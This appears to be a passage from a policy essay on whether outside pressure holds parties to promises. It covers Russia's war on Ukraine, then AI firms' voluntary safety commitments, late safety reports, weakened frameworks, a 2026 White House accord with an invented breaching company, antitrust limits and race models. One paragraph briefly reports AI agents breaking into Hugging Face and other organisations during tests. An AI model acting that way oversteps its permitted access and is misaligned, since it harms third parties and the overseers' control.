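American envoys brought Russian and Ukrainian negotiators together in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026. The talks had resumed after an eight-month break caused by the war with Iran, according to the Ukrainian news report *Трамп поспішає укласти мир до січня, Путін вимагає Донбас* (Glavred, 2026). It cites a Financial Times report that the Trump administration wanted a deal by early January, before Democrats took control of Congress. Trump denied setting a deadline.

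The two sides agreed in principle to exchange 1,000 prisoners each. But according to *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027* (Dixon, 2026), Russia still wanted Ukraine to disarm, renounce NATO and surrender four entire regions, including land that Russian troops had failed to capture. A Ukrainian delegate said after the talks that a deal was possible before the end of the year. *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that by 4 December the parties had not set a date for another round and Russia was attacking Kyiv daily. Britain and France accused Russia of stalling.

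Dixon, a fellow at a British defence institute, argues that the talks themselves reduce the pressure on Russia, because meetings with American envoys ease Putin's isolation and Western governments hesitate to impose new sanctions that might upset the negotiations. The EU's measures that November suggest that European governments were less hesitant than he feared.

### Deterrence, reversal and restraint

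Deterrence clearly failed in 2022, when Russia invaded despite Western governments' threats of severe sanctions. The evidence from 2014 is weaker because Russia seized Crimea so quickly that its opponents had little time to threaten anything specific. That case is evidence about whether a general fear of consequences deters, more than about whether a particular warning does.

Outside pressure has also failed to reverse the invasion. The Ukrainian army forced Russian troops to withdraw from around Kyiv in the spring of 2022 and from the city of Kherson that November, though sanctions may have helped indirectly by making weapons scarcer or more expensive for Russia. In late 2026 Russia still occupied about a fifth of Ukraine. Western estimates of Russian soldiers killed and wounded had passed one million during 2025, and a government that accepts such losses is unlikely to give up its conquests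 to recover frozen money.

There is better evidence that the threat of penalties restrained Russia's partners. In December 2023 the United States threatened to punish foreign banks that helped finance Russia's arms industry. Many Chinese banks began to delay or refuse Russian payments, and China's exports to Russia were lower in March and April 2024 than a year earlier. The banks had much more business to lose in dollars than in Russia. But traders found other ways to pay, and China-Russia trade still reached a record in 2024.

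Fear of losing those partners may also have restrained Russia. In the autumn of 2022, as the Russian army retreated, American officials worried that Russia might use a nuclear weapon. China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed nuclear threats in November. CIA director William Burns said the next month that concerns raised by Xi and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, were having an effect in Moscow. Russia depended on both countries to buy its oil, so their disapproval carried an economic risk that a United Nations vote did not. The United States had also privately warned of catastrophic consequences, and a nuclear strike might have achieved little on the battlefield, so any of these could explain the restraint.

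Russia's neighbours reacted as Blandford would expect. Putin had demanded before the invasion that NATO stop expanding. Finland and Sweden, which had stayed out of military alliances throughout the Cold War, then joined in 2023 and 2024 respectively, and Finland's entry more than doubled the length of Russia's land border with the alliance. The invasion itself probably alarmed the Finns more than the broken promise did.

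It is much harder to tell whether the penalties deterred any other government from a similar attack. China, for example, might conclude that the penalties for invading Taiwan would be too severe, or that it should first move its reserves out of Western reach. Governments considering whether to give up nuclear weapons may draw a different lesson from Ukraine. Five days before the 2022 invasion, Zelensky told a conference in Munich that Ukraine would have the right to doubt everything agreed in 1994 if consultations under the Memorandum failed again.

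## What followed when AI companies fell short of signed commitments

Western governments punished Russia heavily for breaking its promises to Ukraine, but the AI companies that signed safety commitments in 2023 and 2024 faced no agreed penalty for breaking theirs. A company that did so risked little beyond its reputation.

### Two lists of promises

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to search their models for dangerous abilities before release, share what they learned about risks, and protect unreleased models from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, and report publicly on what their most powerful models could do and how they had tested them.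 The last two commitments, on studying AI's risks to society and using it against problems such as cancer, were vaguer.

The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues point out that the White House set no penalty and created no way to monitor the signers.

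On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them, including most of the leading American developers, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu and Elon Musk's xAI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company measured severe risks and which risks it considered intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". However, each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

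At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four AI developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. A month later, Britain was collecting signatures for a longer list of promises. Shutting out the companies whose models posed the danger would have made little sense, as Brewster argued about treaties on shared dangers.

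Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and considers voluntary commitments the weakest. Rost's standard for accountability requires that outsiders can observe what a company does and that some body can both demand an explanation and impose consequences. The Seoul signers promised to make some of their conduct visible, but no government gained any power to punish them.

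### About half marks

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, taken from the commitments' wording. One test was whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it passed. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and test. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

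The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, and Apple came last with 4, or 13%.

Companies did worst at protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds, so the average can't be higher than 21%. The paper gives it as 17% in one place and, incorrectly, as 22.9% in another.

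These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged them to publish anything, and a company has good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. An average of 53% therefore doesn't mean companies broke 47% of their promises. The researchers also sometimes scored generously. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some exploitation.

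Companies tended to pass the tests that also served their business. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The best-known developers may have behaved better because they had more reputation to lose, but they also build the kind of model the commitments were written for, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signers' business practices already fitted the promises better. Unlike King and Lenox's study of the chemical industry, this study did not include companies that had never signed, so it can't show whether signing changed anyone's behaviour.

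### The Paris deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they had a deadline. The Midas Project (2025), an AI watchdog group, treated 10 February 2025 as the deadline and published its results nine days later. It found that ten of the 16 original signers had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Even the frameworks published on time set vague risk thresholds.

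Six of the original 16 signers still had no framework ten months after the deadline, according to a count by METR, a research group that tests AI models. They were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by that December, but two of them, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the 16. An earlier METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that IBM had published a summary of its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

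Neither host government announced a penalty. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that Britain was still adding signers on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

American policy had changed by then. President Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, and at the Paris summit Vice President JD Vance argued for putting growth ahead of safety. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration. Brewster's point about leaders who leave office usually concerns the government that makes a promise, but here it applies to the government that received the 2023 promises, because the Trump administration had little interest in enforcing them.

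### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, claiming that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Within days it made the model available to all its free users. It published no results from safety tests.

Three of the Seoul promises applied to the release. Google had promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". It had promised to be open about how it did this, unless openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. It had also promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders were involved. The Seoul text set no deadline for publishing results and did not require companies to let governments test their models.

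The 2023 commitments were firmer about publishing reports. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) explains that Google had pledged to publish one for every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly met that threshold, judging by Google's own description of the model.

Google told the two reporters on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It did not answer their questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested it. The next day Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said there was no report because the release was "experimental".

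Google published a short model card, a document describing a model and its tests, on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. The model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking, though not yet to a level Google considered dangerous. Google now mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

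On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians published an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI", the British institute by then renamed the AI Security Institute.

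Google told TIME that it had given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release on 25 March, an important detail missing from that reply. The company also named three of its other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Reporters had been asking about government testing since early April.

Whether Google breached the Seoul commitments depends on how strictly one reads them. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google violated the spirit of its promise to assess risks before releasing a model, because its first safety report came almost a month after the release and did not mention outside testing. But it calls Google's failure to say whether governments were involved an explicit violation of the promise to explain what role outsiders play.

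The charge about governments is the stronger of the two, although Google could answer that it eventually explained and that the text set no deadline. Google's claim that the release was experimental is much weaker, because a company that gives a model to hundreds of millions of people has deployed it in any ordinary sense. Like India's 1974 argument about the word "peaceful", this defence relied on a term that the agreement had left undefined.

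The 60 signatories who criticized Google could embarrass the company but not fine it, and the British government had delayed its plans to regulate AI. Google reported that its Gemini app grew from about 400 million monthly users in May 2025 to 650 million in October. Some people may have avoided the app because of the missing report, but too few did to stop its growth.

Other companies also fell short, which probably protected Google. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 without a safety report and published one 22 days later. It issued none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. Meta's report on Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first one. LeVeck and Narang's reasoning about alliances applies here, because observers learn little about one company from a lapse that its rivals share.

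Google's practice did improve. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card the same day, said it had given the British institute early access, and named outside testers. These were close to the changes the parliamentarians had asked for.

The letter may have helped, but the law was also changing. California had passed SB 53 that September, which required large developers, from January 2026, to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model by the time of its release. Google had also signed the European Union's code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google therefore had a legal reason to publish its report on time in November, which it had not done in March.

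### xAI's late framework

xAI met the Paris deadline only with a draft. It set itself a new deadline of 10 May 2025 for the final version and missed it, as Çelebi (2025) reports in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, citing The Midas Project. The final framework by xAI (2025) is dated 20 August, more than six months after the summit.

On 9 July, xAI released a powerful model, Grok 4, without a safety report. Fortune (2025) notes that xAI had not joined the 2023 commitments but had promised in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments. Five days after the launch, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. At the end of August, TIME still reported that xAI had released no safety report for Grok 4, although xAI's model card for the model is dated 20 August.

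Governments reacted very differently to harm that the public could see. Çelebi had written in May 2025 that Grok would undress women in photographs on request. In January 2026 users used Grok to produce sexualised images of real people on a huge scale. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, regulators in other countries opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature within days. Many countries already had laws against such images, so governments did not need a signed AI safety commitment to act. A missing framework, by contrast, had no identifiable victims and, in 2025, broke no law.

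xAI's reputation among specialists did suffer. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), produced by a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, the company fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. But xAI had raised $20 billion from investors in January 2026, at the height of the scandal over the images. Its newer framework, published by xAI (2026) in June, borrows terms from the EU's code of practice. That suggests its lawyers were paying attention to regulators, whatever its managers thought of the index.

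### Changing the promise instead

A company that finds a commitment inconvenient can also rewrite it. The Seoul text allowed for changes in a company's approach, provided the company published them and explained why. Unlike the Limited Test Ban Treaty, it required no advance notice. A company that openly weakens its framework has therefore arguably withdrawn from part of its promise without breaching it.

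In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. It added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

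OpenAI reasoned that strict safeguards on its own model achieve less once the public can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Critics replied that the clause could encourage a race to lower standards. OpenAI had also dropped a requirement to test specially retrained versions of its models and had not listed this among the changes, which led Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, to complain that it was "quietly reducing its safety commitments."

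*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. Suppose four companies each allow themselves to raise the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point above the level their rivals have already created. If they release their models one after another, the chance can rise by four points without any company exceeding its own limit. OpenAI's check on overall danger should make this less likely, although the company would conduct that check itself.

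Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so companies could have made stronger commitments. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as a pause, which makes it hard to prove that they broke a commitment. Some also weakened their frameworks between versions without giving a clear justification.

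Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped a pledge that had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. The pledge had committed it to pause development of a more dangerous model if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company promised instead to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

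Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in an interview that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic added that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace for everyone. This argument is serious and closely resembles the logic of the nuclear test moratorium, in which each government's restraint depended on the others'. But Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a pledge to pause mattered most when they were racing ahead, which was the company's stated reason for dropping it.

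Critics accused Anthropic of abandoning the promise that had set it apart, but no one has published evidence that customers or investors left because of it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments even as their models grew more powerful (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Anthropic still ranked first in the institute's index with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Customers could not find a safer supplier in the index, so Anthropic could weaken its promise and still have the best reputation in the industry.

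### The users who did leave

In the same week that Anthropic dropped its pledge, users punished a different company, OpenAI, over military contracts. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

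The next day, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, the analytics company Sensor Tower estimated. US downloads of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rose by about half in a day, and it became the top free app in Apple's US store. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI then added wording to the contract against domestic surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the agreement.

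A 295% rise in deletions can still involve a small share of users. If one user in 2,000 normally deleted the app each day (an invented figure), about one in 500 would have deleted it that Saturday. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a paid subscription, and some people will have reinstalled it later. OpenAI said that week that it had about 900 million weekly users, and in March it completed a funding round that valued it at $852 billion.

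Still, the episode is the best evidence that an AI company can quickly lose customers over its conduct. Customers left more readily because the dispute was simple to understand, Claude was a close substitute, and switching took minutes. Many users could also imagine themselves as targets of surveillance rather than as bystanders. This fits Armour, Mayer and Polo's finding that companies lose reputation when they harm their own customers.

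This episode is much weaker evidence about signed safety commitments. OpenAI had not broken one by agreeing to work with the Pentagon. Anthropic had withdrawn its best-known safety promise three days before users began rewarding it for refusing the military's terms, and few of them seem to have held the withdrawal against it. Anthropic also received the heaviest government penalty in these cases, for keeping restrictions the government wanted it to drop.

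Employees track safety promises more closely than most customers do. In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on the control of future AI systems. People familiar with the team later told reporters that it never received that much. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. Losing a senior researcher to a rival hurts a company, but there is no reliable count of how many people have left AI companies, or turned down jobs at them, over such concerns.

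### Revenue after the summer of 2026

Two sets of incidents in 2026 gave customers a stronger reason to worry. In July, during a test of hacking ability, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Neither company broke a signed agreement in these incidents, so they are evidence about how customers respond to alarming failures in general.

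OpenAI's sales do not appear to have fallen. In mid-August, press reports put its annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at more than $40 billion. By 29 September, unnamed sources put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, a figure OpenAI had not confirmed. A rise of about 75% in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That figure is also unconfirmed and is too early to show how customers reacted to Anthropic's disclosure.

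Even with confirmed figures, a loss could go unnoticed. A company that would have grown by 10% in a month still reports growth of 7% if an incident drives away customers worth 3%. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares that summer, so researchers could not estimate such losses from share prices, the method Karpoff and his colleagues used for older companies.

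## Could pressure hold a company to the 2026 White House accord?

OpenAI and Anthropic broke no signed agreement when their models attacked other organisations' computers in 2026. On 29 September, both companies and four others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers such attacks. The accord sets no penalty, so a company that ignored it would suffer only if customers, staff, investors, suppliers, rivals or governments withheld their cooperation.

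### One page and four layers of control

The other signers were Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a page of text and a page of signatures. The text calls on each company to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from both and make sure the company fixes any problems.

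Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a former American official is more skeptical in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The official negotiated agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which can make companies reduce security risks from foreign investment. The accord's signers wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers, and the official says any government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should". With that wording, a company could implement none of the layers without contradicting the statement it signed.

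The accord's text is somewhat firmer than this criticism suggests. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a later sentence in which the signers say "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Most readers would take that as a promise, although it has no deadline.

Members of Trump's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set some dates. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA (2026) reported the White House's account of what they decided.

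| Deadline | What the companies should have done | How firmly they promised |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team and hired an external auditor | "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for introducing internal controls | "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place | "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a board committee meeting to review compliance | "will aim" |

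None of these dates had passed by early December 2026. The weakest wording covers the board committee, which is supposed to oversee everything else.

### An invented breach

Suppose an invented signer, Halden, has no outside auditor by 31 December. It says it is still negotiating how much of its code the auditor may see. Meanwhile, it keeps training its next model, which it releases in March.

Halden has some room to deny a breach. The September text contains no dates, and the December dates come from a White House statement. The accord also allows an "evaluator" instead of an auditor, so Halden could name a research group that already tests its models and claim to have complied. But if Halden agreed to hire an auditor by a certain day and didn't, it broke its word in any ordinary sense.

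Halden's decision to keep training is easier to defend. The accord calls for companies to monitor their models during training, but it doesn't require them to stop if the monitoring is missing or reveals something alarming. In this respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, whose signers promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. Halden could also withdraw from the accord, since the text sets no notice period.

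Outsiders would probably find out about the missed date, because journalists can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is. They would find it much harder to judge whether the auditor was any good. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signers did not create a common government-appointed auditor or choose a single method of testing. Each auditor reports to the board of the company it audits, and the accord does not require anyone to publish the findings. A company that hires a pliant auditor and shows it very little could therefore escape criticism more easily than one that is openly late.

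### What Halden could lose

Customers could leave, as some ChatGPT users did over OpenAI's Pentagon contract. But a missing auditor is less newsworthy, and the people most at risk from a badly controlled model may never have bought anything from Halden. Business customers could apply steadier pressure. Large companies often ask software suppliers for an outside audit of their data security, and they could ask for a safety audit too. If a bank refused to renew its contract without one, Halden would have a clear reason to hire an auditor.

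Skilled researchers are hard to replace, and many already worry about their employers' work. According to an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, many of the staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models are too dangerous to release, and some would like to stop training such models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how recruitment can spread good practice (Amodei, 2026). When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying this and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible where companies compete for a few hundred people. However, Halden's employees may own shares, which would give them a financial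 reason to stay quiet.

Investors could sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), so researchers can now see how its share price responds to bad news. Shareholders could also sue a company that misled them about its safety controls. At Meta and at Google's parent company, however, the founders control most of the votes, so other shareholders can't force a change of policy.

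Chip and cloud suppliers could do the most damage. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips, and Nvidia, which sells most of them, signed the accord. But Nvidia would lose sales by refusing to supply Halden, and it couldn't take back chips it had already delivered, just as Canada couldn't take back India's reactor. Google rents computing power to rival developers. If it cut one of them off over a missed deadline, many people would suspect it of using the accord to weaken a competitor. Thompson says this kind of suspicion makes sanctions costly.

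Rivals could advertise that they had auditors and Halden did not. They could also conclude that nobody takes the deadline seriously and delay their own audits.

The federal government could cancel contracts, as it did with Anthropic in February 2026 for reasons unrelated to any safety promise. But Trump has praised the accord for its "self-policing", which suggests that he does not plan to enforce it himself. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation. Such a body could matter if it had real power over its members. American stockbrokers must by law belong to one that can fine them or expel them from the business. The chemical industry's early safety code, which had no such penalties, did not make its members cleaner than other companies.

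Some American states have gone further than the federal government. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions an Illinois law on safety audits and a new California process for validating AI auditors. If state law required Halden to have an audit, the company could be liable for not having one, whatever the accord meant by "should".

### Treating a broken promise as deception

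A company can sometimes be punished for breaking a voluntary promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against deceptive business practices, including claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. Since the late 1990s, the FTC has used this power against companies that published privacy policies and then ignored them. It has also brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary rules for transferring personal data from Europe.

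By the same reasoning, the FTC could argue that Halden attracted customers by claiming that independent experts check its models. Its case would be much stronger if Halden kept advertising its commitment to the accord after missing the deadline. Breaking a promise doesn't by itself make the promise a lie, so the FTC would need to show that Halden never meant to keep it or that Halden misrepresented what it was currently doing. The FTC would also have to show that customers cared about the claim. The accord helps a little with this, because its signers say they want to build "trust with customers and the public".

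The usual remedy is a consent order, a settlement in which the company agrees to stop misleading people and often accepts outside checks for 20 years. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can seek large penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook settled a privacy case with the FTC in 2011 without a fine, then agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating the order. An order would replace Halden's vague promise with a precise one backed by penalties, but probably only after the company had released the model it was training.

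Politics may also deter the FTC from acting. Crowell & Moring lists the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, among the leaders of Trump's task force. He would therefore be deciding whether to prosecute a company for breaking an accord he was helping the president promote. State attorneys general can enforce similar consumer protection laws without his permission.

Enforcement could also make companies promise less. A company that can be sued over a clear public commitment has a good reason to write "should" next time, or to say nothing.

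### Why rivals may not be able to punish together

If the other five signers agreed to stop dealing with Halden until it hired an auditor, they might violate American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts have treated some group boycotts as illegal whatever the motive. A single company is usually free to choose its customers, so Nvidia would face much less legal risk if it acted alone.

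The same problem would affect a stronger accord in which companies promised to slow down. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm to competition, but automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, since its purpose is to stop companies from developing and selling new products.

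Felstead compares several designs for a pause that would begin when a model failed a safety test. If each company decided for itself whether to stop, the legal risk would be low, but a company that stopped alone would achieve little. A formal agreement to stop together would carry the highest legal risk. If each company signed a separate contract with the same auditor, the risk would be somewhere in between, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to work, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

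Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help a company in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls on people outside the market. But a company that lost could owe three times the damage it caused, so its lawyers might advise against taking the risk.

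Trump's signature would not protect the companies from antitrust liability. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved. The accord's audits and board committees don't restrict output, so they are unlikely to create much antitrust risk on their own. Its regular meetings on standards carry more risk. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development.

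Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that his company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He is right about anything OpenAI can do alone. But antitrust law becomes a problem when OpenAI wants to restrain itself only if its rivals do too, which is also when restraint becomes commercially bearable. Felstead prefers to solve this with a statute, because companies that obey a legal duty to stop are not conspiring.

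### If the losses last only two years

In the worked example from the first section, a signer gains 10 by breaking an agreement. It loses 4 from retaliation and 3 a year from lost cooperation, with each year counting for 0.8 of the one before. If the chance of discovery is 0.9 and the yearly losses never end, the expected loss is 14.4, which is more than the signer gains.

If the company counts only the first two years of losses, the total penalty falls from 16 to 8.32. At the same chance of discovery, the expected cost is about 7.5, which is less than the gain of 10, so the company still gains by breaking the accord. Counting four years raises the expected cost only to 9.98, so the company would have to count five years before it was better off keeping its promise.

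An AI developer might well look no more than two years ahead. AI companies are trying to build systems that can design their own successors (recursive self-improvement). The first company to succeed might improve its models so quickly that nobody caught up. Customers and governments would then have to deal with it whatever they thought of its promises, so its later losses would disappear. The prospect of a lasting lead also makes the breach more valuable. If the gain rose from 10 to 15, even the full loss of 14.4 would not deter the company.

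Even a short delay can seem like a serious disadvantage in such a race. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so a company that waits six weeks can expect its competitors to advance in the meantime.

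Anthropic's delay also shows that a company will sometimes accept this cost even when no law or penalty forces it to. It announced the delay only eleven days after its shares began trading. But the accord didn't require the delay, so it is weak evidence of whether the accord deters anyone. Smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News, and will make up some of the lost time.

Dependence on suppliers discourages a breach, because losing chips or cloud computing would hurt the company immediately. If the threat of a cut-off raised retaliation from 4 to 7, the expected cost would be about 10.2 even with a two-year horizon, and the breach would no longer be worthwhile. Staff who resign in protest also reduce the gain from a breach by slowing the company down.

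The stock market can give executives a reason to care about a company's long-term losses. A share price reflects profits that investors expect many years from now, so if they believed Halden would lose customers for a decade after a breach, the price would fall at once. Executives who own shares would lose money that week, even if they planned to leave within two years. But the price falls only if investors expect a loss, and the studies of polluters suggest they often expect none when a company harms people it doesn't trade with. Some investors might buy more shares if they thought the breach would help Halden win the race.

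The gain of 10 is probably much too high for a missed auditor deadline. Hiring an auditor costs a large developer little relative to its revenue, so Halden might gain only 1 by putting it off. Even the two-year cost of 7.5 would easily deter that, though 7.5 may be too high. The temptation becomes serious when the auditor asks for a month of extra tests, or finds a reason to hold back a model that a rival is about to match. Pressure may therefore get companies to hire auditors but not to act on an unwelcome report.

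### A race in which breakers pay

The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues modelled such a race mathematically in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022). Each company in the model chooses whether to take safety precautions. A company that skips them moves faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Companies tend to copy whichever behaviour earns the most.

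In an example with invented numbers, two companies compete for a prize worth 100. Skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, which raises the prize's value to 150 because it arrives sooner, but brings a 50% risk of disaster. If both are careful, they share the prize and get 50 each. If both skip precautions, each has a 50% chance of getting 75, for an expected value of 37.5. So each company would prefer that both were careful.

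But if only one company is careful, it gets nothing, while the other wins the race and expects 75, half of 150. Each company therefore does better by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, and they both end up with 37.5.

Suppose instead that both companies sign a commitment to be careful, and that a company caught breaking it has to slow down to its rival's pace. The breaker gets only half of the original prize and still runs the 50% risk, so it expects 25, whereas it would have received 50 by keeping the commitment.

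Han and colleagues found that commitments of this kind led to good outcomes in all the short races they studied, whether rivals or an institution imposed the penalty. Penalising every company that took risks, including those that had promised nothing, sometimes made matters worse by slowing useful innovation when the danger was small.

That result supports voluntary agreements only if they carry penalties, and the accord has none. In the model, a company that causes a disaster loses its own gains. Much of the harm from a real disaster could fall on other people, in which case a real company would have less reason to be careful than one in the model.

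### Law, shared limits or self-policing

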